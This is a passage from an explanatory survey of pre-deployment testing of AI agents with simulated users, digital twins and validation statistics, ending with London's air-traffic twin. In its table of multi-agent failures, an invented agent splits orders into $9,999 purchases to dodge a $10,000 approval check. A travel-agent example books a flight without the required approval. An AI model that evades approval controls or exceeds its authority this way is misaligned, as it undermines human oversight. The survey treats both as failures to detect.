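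Some of that gap may come from the selection of tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks probably failed by chance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by grouping tasks according to their average success with all the simulators. They had 451 people attempt all 165 tasks, in three separate batches, and compared them with 31 simulators. Success rates differed by 8.1 points between batches of people, and by 9.6 to 22.0 points between people and the simulators listed in the main results. The best simulators thus predicted people's success rates nearly as well as another group of people would have.

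The simulators were much less like people in conversation. Zhou and colleagues combined four measures of behaviour, the gap in success rates and the accuracy of the simulators' ratings of the agent into a score from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. On communication style, that simulator scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas people would complain. Overall, this made the tasks easier and raised the agent's success rate above its rate with people. The four models trained specially to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, lower than most general-purpose models.

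The choice of simulator also affects the result. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate on all 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. An apparent improvement of a few percentage points between two versions of an agent could therefore be due to a change of simulator.

A simulated customer may also represent some people much better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated and real success rates differed by 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

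Two earlier studies, both from 2025, reached similar conclusions. Naous and others, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that better assistants don't make better simulated users. Lu and others, cited by Seshadri and colleagues, compared simulated shoppers with real online sessions step by step and found large differences.

The "real" users in both 2026 studies were participants acting out a customer's instructions. A customer with their own money at stake may be more persistent or angrier. For safety testing, the most worrying difference is that simulated users are more patient than real ones, because a failure that occurs only when a customer argues or changes their mind may never appear in the twin. Wang and colleagues ask testers who rely on simulated people either to justify the simulation with evidence from real people or to repeat the test with a different simulator and report whether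 the conclusion changes.

### Failures that arise between agents

Reid and colleagues list six types of failure to look for when one organisation runs several language-model agents together, and illustrate each with an invented case.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Agents accept another agent's mistake and build on it | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents order materials and book trucks to match |
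| Communication failure | Two agents understand a message differently | A grid agent reports a fragile substation as "stable", and a publicity agent announces that power is back to normal |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share a blind spot | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce a claim instead of checking it | A planning panel adopts the first agent's one-sided marketing idea |
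| Deficient theory of mind | An agent fails to allow for what others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices and ends the surge |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue separate targets at the organisation's expense | One agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, and another splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 |

Whether a twin can show these failures depends on how it represents the agents. A cascade may start with an unusual mistake that a behaviour model fitted to typical conduct would not reproduce. To find a shared blind spot, a tester has to run each agent on the base model it uses in the real system. If the tester saves money by running all of them on one cheap model, the twin will have a monoculture that the real system may lack. The contest over purchase orders develops only if both agents can remember and respond to each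 other's earlier moves, so short runs with frozen memories would miss it.

Reid and colleagues call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing for multi-agent systems". In it, testers can vary the number of agents, interrupt their messages, or add one that malfunctions. But they regard simulation as only the start of a four-stage process:

1. **Simulation and probing.** Simplified scenarios give early signs of how the agents behave together.
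2. **Sandboxed testing.** The agents work under realistic constraints but remain isolated from the real system.
3. **Pilot.** The agents do real work on a small scale, with additional controls and closer human supervision.
4. **Full deployment with monitoring.** Staff watch for known failures and have ways to discover new ones.

Each stage tests the assumptions made in the previous one, and any discrepancy should be investigated before the next stage begins. A weakness of the pilot is that the extra supervisors may correct coordination problems that will reappear once the supervisors leave.

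The report also suggests multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. With a factor of 5, a simulated rate of 2% becomes an estimate of 10% in deployment. The factor is hard to choose, and the report gives no formula for it. Multiplication also doesn't help when the simulation shows no failures, because the estimate remains zero.

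### A simulated market

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market with a large population of agents. Assistant agents buy for customers, and service agents sell for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with some of them, receives offers and pays for one.

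An order succeeds only if it includes everything the customer asked for. Each customer values a successful order at twice the average price of the items. If that average is $10, a successful order at $9 leaves her $11 better off, but the same order from a restaurant without the outdoor seating she requested leaves her $9 worse off. The market's consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers.

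When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, the assistants running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. With a more realistic search, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

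All the models chose the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, and the third rarely or never. Accepting the first offer does no harm if the offers are equally good, so a test of one assistant with one seller would not reveal a problem. In a market, however, this bias would reward businesses for answering quickly rather than for offering better food or lower prices.

The agents in these experiments did not learn from one round to the next, so the results don't show whether sellers would begin to compete on speed. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Above all, the marketplace isn't modeled on any particular market, so it can't be used to estimate how large an effect would be in a real one. An operator could look for the same failures in a twin loaded with its own catalogue, search system and agents.

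### Proposals for testing company agents

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose testing whether an agent follows the rules of its industry. A program would generate the tests from an ontology, a structured description of the industry's roles, regulations and measures. For each regulation, it would create at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which the agent should refuse to break it. For a rule with a threshold, such as reporting transactions above $10,000, it would add cases just above and just below the limit. An agent that passed 95% of its tests would receive a signed certificate and could be deployed. A person would decide whether to deploy an agent that scored from 80% to 95%, and an agent with a lower score would be blocked.

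Tuan and Sanyal have tested only scenario generation. They compared four ways of prompting a language model to write scenarios for finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and for banking and insurance in Vietnam. Each method produced 450 scenarios, and the model that wrote them, Claude Sonnet 4, also judged whether they covered 125 legal requirements. The ontology method covered 48.3% of the requirements, while a method that crossed invented customer types with categories of situation covered 33.1%. The ontology method's leads over a plain prompt and over a prompt with unstructured extracts from the same ontology were not statistically significant.

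Better coverage did not lead to better detection of faults. Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, and the ontology scenarios exposed 40% of them, the lowest share of the four methods. Ontology scenarios written by two other models exposed 51% and 56%. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist of legal requirements and founded the company that develops the platform, so an independent replication would be valuable.

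The program that would run the simulations and the gate that would block deployment exist only as designs. Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank where a "simulation gate" found a fault in how an agent converted names, after the agent had missed two matches on a sanctions list, but this is hard to reconcile with their later statement that the gate is a proposal. They call the pass marks illustrative, and no agent in the pilot reached 95%. The certificate would apply to a particular version of the code, the model and the ontology. It doesn't cover the agent's memory, so an agent could learn new habits and its certificate would remain valid until it expired. Tuan and Sanyal leave certifying groups of agents for future work.

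Wang and colleagues propose an "agentic living lab", a way to set up and record tests. Each test covers a whole service episode, such as a business trip from the request to the final settlement, so evaluators can distinguish a completed task from an acceptable one. For example, a travel agent that books the right flight without the required approval has completed the task but exceeded its authority. These two results are kept separate instead of being averaged.

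For each human role, the tester states whether a real person, a recording, a set of rules or an AI agent plays it. For an AI agent, the tester records its model, instructions and memory and keeps them fixed. The tester must also report which parts of the environment are software, twins or physical equipment, and what changes in meaning when one replaces another.

Wang and colleagues' proposal is at an earlier stage than Tuan and Sanyal's. They have released data formats, sample test cases and a small program that checks some of the rules, but they have not tried the method on a working service. Their travel and factory examples are invented, and they leave open whether AI agents can stand in for people well enough and whether results would stay the same when physical equipment replaces a simulation.

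## Checking the twin against the real system

A twin can start from a sound snapshot, run the agents' actual code and still make wrong predictions. Validation compares its outputs with measurements of the real system to check whether the twin is accurate enough for its purpose. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) uses a 1979 definition under which a model is valid only for a particular range of conditions, with a particular accuracy and for a particular purpose. Using the model under other conditions or for another purpose requires validating it again.

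A twin produces results whether or not it has been checked against the real system, so the check is easy to skip. In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, Ko and Lin (2026) had a language model propose changes to four virtual lines that sort surgical instruments, and used a twin to reject proposals that were too slow. They rejected two batches this way, but they leave the comparison with physical measurements to later work, so the rejected plans might have worked on a real line.

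### A procedure for validation

Suppose the makers of the two chargers want to use a twin of the house to approve updates. The first six steps below follow the workflow for network twins recommended by do Amaral and Sofia, and the seventh follows from the definition above.

1. State the intended use. The twin will help decide whether an update can go into this house, so it has to predict whether the load will exceed 10 kilowatts.
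2. Choose the quantities that matter for that use. The nightly peak load matters, and so does the time a change in load takes to appear on the meter. The monthly electricity bill doesn't, though it may be easier to match.
3. Set a tolerance for each quantity before collecting any data. If the makers plan to approve updates with a simulated peak of up to 9.5 kilowatts, the twin's peak must not be more than 0.5 kilowatts too low.
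4. Decide in advance which runs to exclude, such as nights with a power cut, and apply the same rule to the house and the twin.
5. Run the same tests in both at the same time, for equally long. The data must be new, because a twin will usually match the data that engineers used to tune it.
6. Compare whole distributions as well as averages. Report how many runs there were, how many were excluded, and whether the twin met each tolerance.
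7. Record the validity domain, the range of conditions in which the twin met its tolerances. Here it might be winter nights with one or two cars at home, loads of up to 10 kilowatts, and the present version of the agents.

The makers lack data for the last step because they want to know about loads above 10 kilowatts, which a well-run house never has. Mertens and Denil point out that a system in normal operation provides data only about its normal operating conditions. To get the missing data, the makers need to run a harmless experiment. They could turn each charger down to 2 kilowatts, start both at once, and measure how quickly the meter responds.

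### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The cumulative distribution of a set of measurements gives, for every value *x*, the share of measurements that are no larger than *x*. Call it *F* for the real system and *G* for the twin. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves, and the Wasserstein distance is the area between them:

*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| and *W* = ∫ |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| d*x*

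The first is a share between 0 and 1, and the second has the same unit as the measurements. When both sets are the same size, you can find *W* by sorting each set, pairing the values in order, and averaging the absolute differences.

Here are five invented message delays from a real network and five from its twin, in milliseconds.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
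| Real network | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 38 | 20 |
| Twin | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| Difference | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 6.4 |

The twin and the real network have the same mean delivery time. But after 17 milliseconds the real network has delivered four of its five messages and the twin has delivered none, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.8. The Wasserstein distance is 6.4 milliseconds, and half of that comes from the real network's one slow message.

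Neither the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance nor the Wasserstein distance is a reliable guide to rare events. Suppose a tester compares 100 message delays from the twin with 100 from the real network. Ninety-nine match, but the slowest message takes 20 milliseconds in the twin and 5,000 in the real network. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is only 0.01, which would pass almost any tolerance. The Wasserstein distance is 49.8 milliseconds, but it would be the same if every message were 49.8 milliseconds late, which might not matter at all. If an agent issues a new charging permit after waiting a second for the old one, the tester should compare the share of messages that take more than a second, which is 1% in the real network and zero in the twin.

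The number of measurements matters too. If 1% of messages take more than a second, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Chance can also make an accurate twin look inaccurate, because two samples of 100 from the same distribution will have a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance above 0.19 about one time in twenty. With a million measurements, a statistical test will detect differences too small to affect any decision. The tester should therefore compare the distance, with its margin of error, to the tolerance rather than to zero.

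### What the comparison showed for a network twin

do Amaral and Sofia measured their real Wi-Fi network in 629 sessions over eight days in May 2026 and its twin in 70 sessions over two days in June. Each session ran the same three test commands. Two of them measured throughput, one with TCP, a protocol that resends lost data, and one with UDP, which doesn't.

| Measurement | Real network | Twin |
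|---|---|---|
| Mean UDP throughput | 7.12 Mbit/s | 7.15 Mbit/s |
| Mean TCP throughput | 9.19 Mbit/s | 3.68 Mbit/s |
| Mean variation in delay | 2.02 ms | 1.30 ms |
| Mean packet loss | 8.49% | 8.50% |

The twin's median delay is close to the real network's, but the twin lacks both the very long delays and the short ones. Its shortest delay was 19.9 milliseconds, and 48% of the real delays were shorter than that, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two delay distributions is at least 0.48. For TCP throughput, the distance is at least 0.76, because 76% of the real sessions were faster than 5 megabits per second and the twin never exceeded 4.9. So far, do Amaral and Sofia haven't found the cause.

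The close match in packet loss depends on excluding five twin sessions in which the UDP test lost every packet while the other tests worked. With those sessions included, the twin's mean loss would be 15.0%.

This comparison does not yet count as validation under do Amaral and Sofia's own workflow, because the two sets of measurements come from different weeks and the reasons for excluding data differ between the network and the twin. They acknowledge both points and call the study a proof of concept. An engineer could still reasonably use this twin to see how typical delays respond to a new route.

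### Actions that nobody took

Even a perfect match with logged data would leave the twin's what-if runs largely untested, because those runs simulate decisions the agents did not make and the logs record only what followed from their actual decisions.

Suppose a delivery company has logs of 1,000 trips. Its dispatcher sent the van on a detour in 800 of them, and 600 of those trips arrived on time. She chose the detour when a driver phoned to report a jam ahead, but the company doesn't log phone calls. It now wants to test an AI agent that would send every van on the detour.

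Of the vans that took the detour, 75% arrived on time, so a twin that predicts 75% for the new agent matches the log perfectly. But nobody knows how many of the other 200 vans would have arrived on time by the detour. If none had, the total would be 600 of the 1,000 vans, and if all had, it would be 800, so the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Logs of a million similar trips would not narrow that range. The 75% rate may not hold for the other 200 vans, because the reported jams affected both the dispatcher's choice and the vans' arrival. When such an influence is not recorded, it is called an unmeasured confounder.

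Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, turn this reasoning into a test. They call a twin correct if, for every starting state and every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same distribution as the real system's would. The twin doesn't have to predict any single case. Logged data can show that a twin is wrong, but no amount of it can establish on its own that a twin is correct if there was any chance of the agents acting differently from the sequence in question.

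In the delivery example, a twin that predicts 90% is outside the range. The test also has to allow for chance, which Cornish and colleagues do with Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average is likely to be from its true value. With 1,000 logged trips and 1,000 simulated ones, the margin is 4.3 percentage points on each side. The top of the range could then be as high as 84.3%, and the twin's true prediction as low as 85.7%. The prediction is still above the range, so the test rejects the twin, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a correct one. With 100 trips of each kind, the margins would be 13.6 points and the test would be inconclusive.

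A twin that predicts 62% passes this test, even though the figure in the log is 75%. Predictions of 62%, 75% and 79% could each be correct, and the log doesn't contain enough information to determine which one is, so the method can refute a twin but can't certify one.

The range is as wide as the share of cases in which someone acted differently, here 20 percentage points. For a long sequence of actions, nearly everyone will have acted differently at some step, so the range becomes too wide to be useful. Cornish and colleagues narrow it by looking at cases that developed in a particular way, where the chosen sequence may have been common. If a record departs from the sequence at the third action, they check only what happened before that point and assume the worst possible outcome. They prove that nobody can narrow the range further without extra assumptions.

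In a case study, Cornish and colleagues tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, on records of 11,677 intensive care patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The study covered the first four hours of treatment. Each hour, doctors chose among 25 dose combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, so there were 390,625 possible treatment sequences. The researchers used 5% of the records to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 bodily measurements, then tested these hypotheses by comparing the remaining records with 26,115 simulated patients.

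The test found errors in 10 of the 14 measurements. Blood chloride had the most, with 24 of 94 hypotheses rejected. Without the narrower ranges, the test would have rejected only 1 of 46. Pulse's chloride levels and skin temperatures were too low, and its sodium and glucose levels were too high. Developers can use such results to find the faulty part of the model, and users can avoid relying on those outputs. In one comparison of bicarbonate levels, the twin was close to the patients' recorded average but failed the test in the first hour. In another, it was further from the average but passed, so a direct comparison with the records would have ranked the two cases the wrong way round.

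The test needs no information about how the twin works or why people acted as they did. It assumes that the records are independent and come from the same process, and that this process stays the same when people use the twin. Both assumptions are hard to meet with groups of adaptive agents. If the vans delay one another, the company has to treat each day of the entire fleet as one record. The dispatcher never sent the entire fleet on the detour on the same day, so the range would be 0% to 100%, and the test could not refute any prediction.

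More informative evidence requires stronger assumptions or an experiment. The company could send some vans, chosen by lottery, on the detour, which removes the influence of the phone calls. With software agents, an operator can instead record everything an agent read before it acted. If the record is complete, there is no hidden reason for the choice, and testers can compare cases in which the agent had the same information but happened to choose differently. If an agent always makes the same choice in a given situation, testers still have no data about the alternatives.

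### Noticing that the twin has gone out of date

A real system keeps changing after its twin has passed these checks, as parts wear out and people buy new appliances. In continuous validation, a monitor repeats the comparison while the system is running.

Mertens and Denil assume that nobody can interrupt the system for experiments, so they treat each piece of ordinary work as an experiment. If the work never pauses, the monitor can use a fixed period, such as the last five minutes. It simulates the same work several times with slightly different starting values, to allow for measurement error, and calculates the difference between the measurements and the simulations. If the difference exceeds a threshold, a program re-estimates the model's parameters from the recorded data. If the model still doesn't match, its structure is wrong and someone has to find a new one. The method does not solve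 this problem.

They tried this on a laboratory version of a harbour crane, about 50 centimetres high, which moves a 5-centimetre container. They set each threshold at the largest error in 10 normal runs. Then they created a mismatch by raising the crane's top speed in the model without changing the crane. They tested five increases, between 2% and 20%, with 10 runs at each.

Whether the monitor detected a mismatch depended on how it measured the error. The average relative error in the crane's position revealed a mismatch of 2%. The root-mean-square error in position, which gives large deviations more weight, revealed only mismatches of 10% or more. A third measure, which divides each error by the spread of the simulated values and combines the results, often stayed below its threshold even for larger mismatches. In an earlier trial run entirely in simulation, all the measures had detected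 a wrong rope length. A monitor that works in simulation therefore still needs to be tested on the real system.

Setting the threshold at the largest of 10 normal errors also causes many false alarms. If all normal runs are alike, the next one has a 1 in 11 chance of producing a larger error than the previous 10. A crane that makes 100 moves a day would set off about nine false alarms daily for each measure, and any of these alarms could trigger an unnecessary change to the model.

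Re-estimating a twin's parameters can make it less accurate. In Mertens and Denil's work on a crane, the measured top speed was 0.282 metres per second, but the re-estimated values averaged 0.294 and typically varied by 0.024 from run to run. That variation is larger than a 5% mismatch, which would be only 0.014. When they started the estimation from a lower guess, the average was 0.279 and the variation fell to 0.010.

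### When the agents cause the change

Mertens and Denil suspect that some of their error measures failed because a higher top speed in the model also made the crane's controller plan a different path, which may need a different threshold. Updating an agent can similarly change its behavior and take the system into conditions that nobody has checked, even if the model of the environment is as accurate as before.

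A monitor that measures only the combined result can't distinguish a change in the environment from a change in an agent, and the wrong correction may hide the problem. Suppose one of the house's agents learns to charge its car for an extra hour at 5 a.m., while its frozen copy in the twin doesn't. The meter will then read 7 kilowatts more than the twin predicts for that hour. If the correction program can adjust only the model of the other appliances, it will add a 7-kilowatt appliance at 5 a.m. The twin will match the meter again and the alarm will stop, but a what-if run in which that car is away will still include its 7 kilowatts.

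Checking the model of the house and the copies of the agents separately avoids this mistake. Testers can feed the agents' recorded actions into the model of the house and see whether it produces the right load. They can also give the recorded meter readings to the copies of the agents and see whether they choose the same actions. In this example, the model of the house would pass and the copy of the agent would fail. Language-model agents may answer differently each time, so testers have to repeat the second check many times and compare how often each action occurs.

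Neither check can validate an update before its release, because there are no real measurements of the new behaviour yet. Testers can, however, run the updated agents in the twin and see whether the conditions the agents create lie within the recorded validity domain. If the domain covers message rates of up to 100 per second and the new agents send 400, the results are guesses, even if the twin has matched the real system perfectly for months.

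### Checking how the parts affect one another

A twin can represent every agent correctly on its own and still be wrong about the group. Suppose the two chargers in the house run together every other minute, while in the twin they take turns. In both cases, each charger is on half the time and the total load, including 2 kilowatts of other appliances, averages 9 kilowatts. But the load in the house jumps between 2 and 16 kilowatts, while in the twin it stays at 9, so the twin shows no overload.

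In this case, the distribution of the total load would reveal the error. Agents that influence one another through messages may have no shared meter, so testers have to choose measurements that involve more than one agent, such as how often two agents act at the same moment, how long one takes to respond to another, and how many agents repeat a false statement that one of them makes. A stronger check is to pause one agent briefly in both the twin and the real system and compare what the others do.

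An early example of how much such details matter comes from automated driving. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. Despite the title, these were general-purpose simulators and did not take in data from a running car. The scene was simple, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. In each simulator, a program ran 40 searches of two and a half hours each, varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. The searches produced 400 scenarios per simulator, all ending in a collision or a near miss. Borg and colleagues called a scenario unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each scenario in the other simulator.

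| Where the search found them | Unsafe scenarios | Still unsafe in the other simulator | Pedestrian detected there | No longer a near miss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 0 | 24 |

Only about a third of the PreScan failures occurred in Pro-SiVIC, even though the totals were similar, at 229 and 236. Most of the others did not recur because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough. Small differences in how each moves can cause this. At 20 metres per second, a car that is a quarter of a second late is 5 metres further back. When Borg and colleagues ran the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian differed by at least 5 metres in 59 of them. The estimated time to collision, which depends on the simulated sensors, differed even more.

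One broader conclusion held in both simulators. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in every scenario the searches produced with the car at 72 kilometres per hour or more. Neither simulator was compared with a real road, so the study shows how much the results depend on the simulator, but not which simulator was closer to reality.

Later work used such disagreements to decide which failures to trust. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested lane-keeping software in two simulators and gave priority to failures that occurred in both. Together, the simulators predicted the software's failures on a digital twin better than either did alone, though the digital twin was itself a model. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found that searching with several simulators was more effective than searching with one at revealing failures that don't depend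 on the simulator. It recommends rerunning any failure in a second simulator and reports that the best combination of simulators depends on how the tested system tends to fail.

Failures that appear in more than one simulator are good ones to investigate first, but disagreement between simulators is a poor reason to discard the rest. According to Borg and colleagues, PreScan concentrates on mechanics and Pro-SiVIC on sensors. A failure that occurs only when low sun blinds a camera might therefore appear in just one of them, and it could still occur in the real system.

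## A worked case: the twin of London's airspace

Project Bluebird built a digital twin from raw radar data and used it to test AI agents, which examiners graded much as they grade trainee air traffic controllers. The project is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls much of the UK's airspace. The twin copies the airspace of the London Area Control Centre, where aircraft fly above 19,500 feet between airports. Controllers there tell pilots when to climb, descend or turn. These instructions, called clearances, must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

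### From radar to simulated traffic

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin takes in each aircraft's radar position about every 6 seconds. The twin also takes in flight plans, clearances, weather, and the agreements between neighbouring controllers on where and at what height to hand over each aircraft. The archive covers over 20 million flights since 2016. Agents can read the wind forecast, but the simulated aircraft fly in a different wind that the agents can't see.

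Operational records need correcting before a twin can use them. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, give the example of a clearance to descend when ready, which the air traffic system may record by default as "descend now". A simulated aircraft following that record would start descending too early. The team uses the radar track to find when the pilot began to descend, and relabels the clearance accordingly.

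The project also has a live feed. Pepper and colleagues write that it lets the twin copy current traffic with little delay, while Keane and colleagues write that the ability to handle live data is still in development.

The airspace has 32 basic sectors, which controllers merge into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on traffic. A user of the twin chooses one or more sectors to simulate, and an agent controls the aircraft there. Everywhere else, the twin replays recorded traffic. When an aircraft enters a simulated sector, the simulator takes over its movement until it leaves the London airspace.

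This gives the agent realistic arrivals, but as in any replay, the traffic outside its sector can't react to its mistakes. One remedy is to have people control the neighbouring sectors. Karp and Iannotta described an early trial in *Aerospace America* in which an agent controlled recorded traffic in the London Middle sector while human controllers directed the sector above it. The controllers' comments also helped the developers make the twin more realistic.

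Simulating the aircraft is difficult because controllers don't know an aircraft's weight, its engine settings or exactly how its pilot will fly. The industry's standard model, BADA, calculates one path for each type of aircraft from an energy equation. Without two correction factors, the equation is:

rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed / weight

Suppose an airliner with a mass of 65 tonnes is flying at 200 metres per second, and its drag exceeds its thrust by 30,000 newtons. It will descend at about 1,850 feet per minute. If drag exceeds thrust by 36,000 newtons instead, it will descend at about 2,220 feet per minute. After three minutes, the heights in the two cases differ by 1,100 feet, which is more than the required vertical separation.

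Bluebird's model keeps the energy equation but learns the drag and airspeed from past flights. For drag *D* at height *h* during a descent, the formula is:

*D*(*h*) = *μ*(*h*) + *α*₁*φ*₁(*h*) + *α*₂*φ*₂(*h*) + …

Here *μ* is the average drag at each height, and each *φ* is a typical way flights depart from that average, such as more drag towards the end of the descent. The weights *α* set how strongly each pattern applies. Airspeed has a similar formula. For every simulated aircraft, the program draws new weights from a distribution fitted to flights of the same type, so two Boeing 737s will descend differently but both will satisfy the energy equation. With all the weights at zero, the model gives a single prediction, which agents and controllers can use for planning.

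The twin simulates the whole London airspace at about 10 times real time, a single sector at about 50 times, and the simplest scenarios at up to 200 times. Simulating a year of traffic in one sector would therefore take about a week.

### The tree of claims and evidence

Keane and colleagues are building an assurance case for the twin. It has the structure of a safety case, but its top claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents, both in real sectors and in NATS's training exercises. Four branches below that claim contain eleven main claims in total. The team divides each of these into narrower claims until it can attach evidence, along with the assumptions behind the evidence and the reasons for choosing it.

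| Branch | Standard of comparison | Example of something the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The real airspace | Radar records have no large gaps |
| Virtual environment | The processed data | No aircraft is missing from a replay |
| Aircraft model | The replay | Simulated descents vary as much as real ones |
| Agents | Experienced controllers | An agent matches them on measures such as efficiency |

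The first three branches help the team locate errors. For example, the twin rounds the time of each clearance to the nearest radar update. Comparing the replay with the processed data reveals the resulting position error, so the team will not attribute it to the aircraft model. But each branch depends on the one before. If the radar data are wrong, the replay and the aircraft model can match them perfectly and still be wrong about the airspace.

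One line of the argument narrows from the aircraft model to descents, then to those by the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in this airspace. The evidence is a comparison of simulated descents with real ones that the team had kept out of the training data. The "transition" in the table is the height at which pilots switch between two ways of measuring speed.

| Quantity | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Wasserstein distance |
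|---|---|---|
| Airspeed above the transition | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Airspeed below the transition | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
| Descent rate above the transition | 0.145 | 180 feet per minute |
| Descent rate below the transition | 0.149 | 187 feet per minute |
| Time to the bottom of the descent | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |

In the last row, the share of aircraft that have reached the bottom differs between the twin and reality by up to almost 16 percentage points. When descent times are matched in order, they differ by 31.8 seconds on average. An aircraft travelling at 400 knots covers 3.5 nautical miles in that time.

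Keane and colleagues set no maximum for these distances, so no result could have counted as a failure. They check whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of the model improve on old ones. The table therefore describes how accurate the twin is without showing that it is accurate enough. They write that they do not yet consider the twin assured for its intended use, and they use the case to set out what evidence is still needed.

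At a minimum, the model's single predictions should beat those of BADA, the standard model, and for descending 737-800s they did. The average error in airspeed was 16.8 knots, compared with 23.0 for BADA (27% smaller), and the average error in descent rate was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 (44% smaller). Still, an error of 566 feet per minute that lasted two minutes would put the predicted height off by more than 1,100 feet, so an agent that relies on these predictions needs wide margins.

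The test data came from the week beginning 1 July 2019, and the model's training data came from July to September 2019, so the model may have learned from some of the flights it was tested on. A week from a later year would have been a harder test and more relevant to agents meant to handle today's traffic.

A stricter standard applies to another part of the twin, which uses a language model to turn written requests into traffic scenarios. Keane and colleagues require it to meet every request for a given number of aircraft, routes and conflicts. GPT-5 did so after a program pointed out its mistakes and let it try again. This shows that the generator follows instructions on a coarse grid, with points 20 nautical miles apart. The tree has a separate claim that the scenarios resemble real traffic, and the team still has to work out which requests would produce realistic ones.

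### Copying the college simulator

The agents took their exams in the twin's copy of Medway, a fictional sector. NATS's trainees practise on the original, where the college's own simulator moves the aircraft. The twin also reproduces the college's 31 practice exercises and its exams.

To check the copy, the team took logs of trainees' sessions and issued the same clearances at the same times in the twin. It then compared the aircraft's positions in the twin with those in the original sessions every 6 seconds. College instructors suggested error limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, because smaller errors were unlikely to change which aircraft come into conflict. Pepper and colleagues report average errors well below both limits in all 31 practice exercises.

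In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) also counted how many aircraft stayed within the limits in the three exam exercises, because an average over many aircraft can hide one that is badly wrong.

| Exam exercise | Trainee sessions | Aircraft within the limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
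| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The team checked the remaining aircraft by hand to make sure that their errors neither created nor removed a conflict.

This is good evidence that the agents took the same exam as a trainee, but it compares one simulator with another, so it isn't evidence about real aircraft. The college simulator also leaves out the natural variation between flights, so the exams didn't use the probabilistic model. The project's evidence of realism and its published exam grades therefore concern different parts of the twin, and together they don't support a claim about how an agent would perform over London.

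### How the examiners graded the agents

NATS's basic course lasts five months and follows requirements set by the UK's aviation regulator. Carvell and colleagues adapted the course for software in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. They kept safety, controlling (choosing and timing instructions well), planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors. They dropped radio communication and human factors, and fixed the handover agreements in advance. The agents could practise on the course exercises as often as their developers liked, but the exam exercises stayed hidden.

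An exam consists of three half-hour runs. An instructor watches each one, grades every competency on a four-point scale and writes a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

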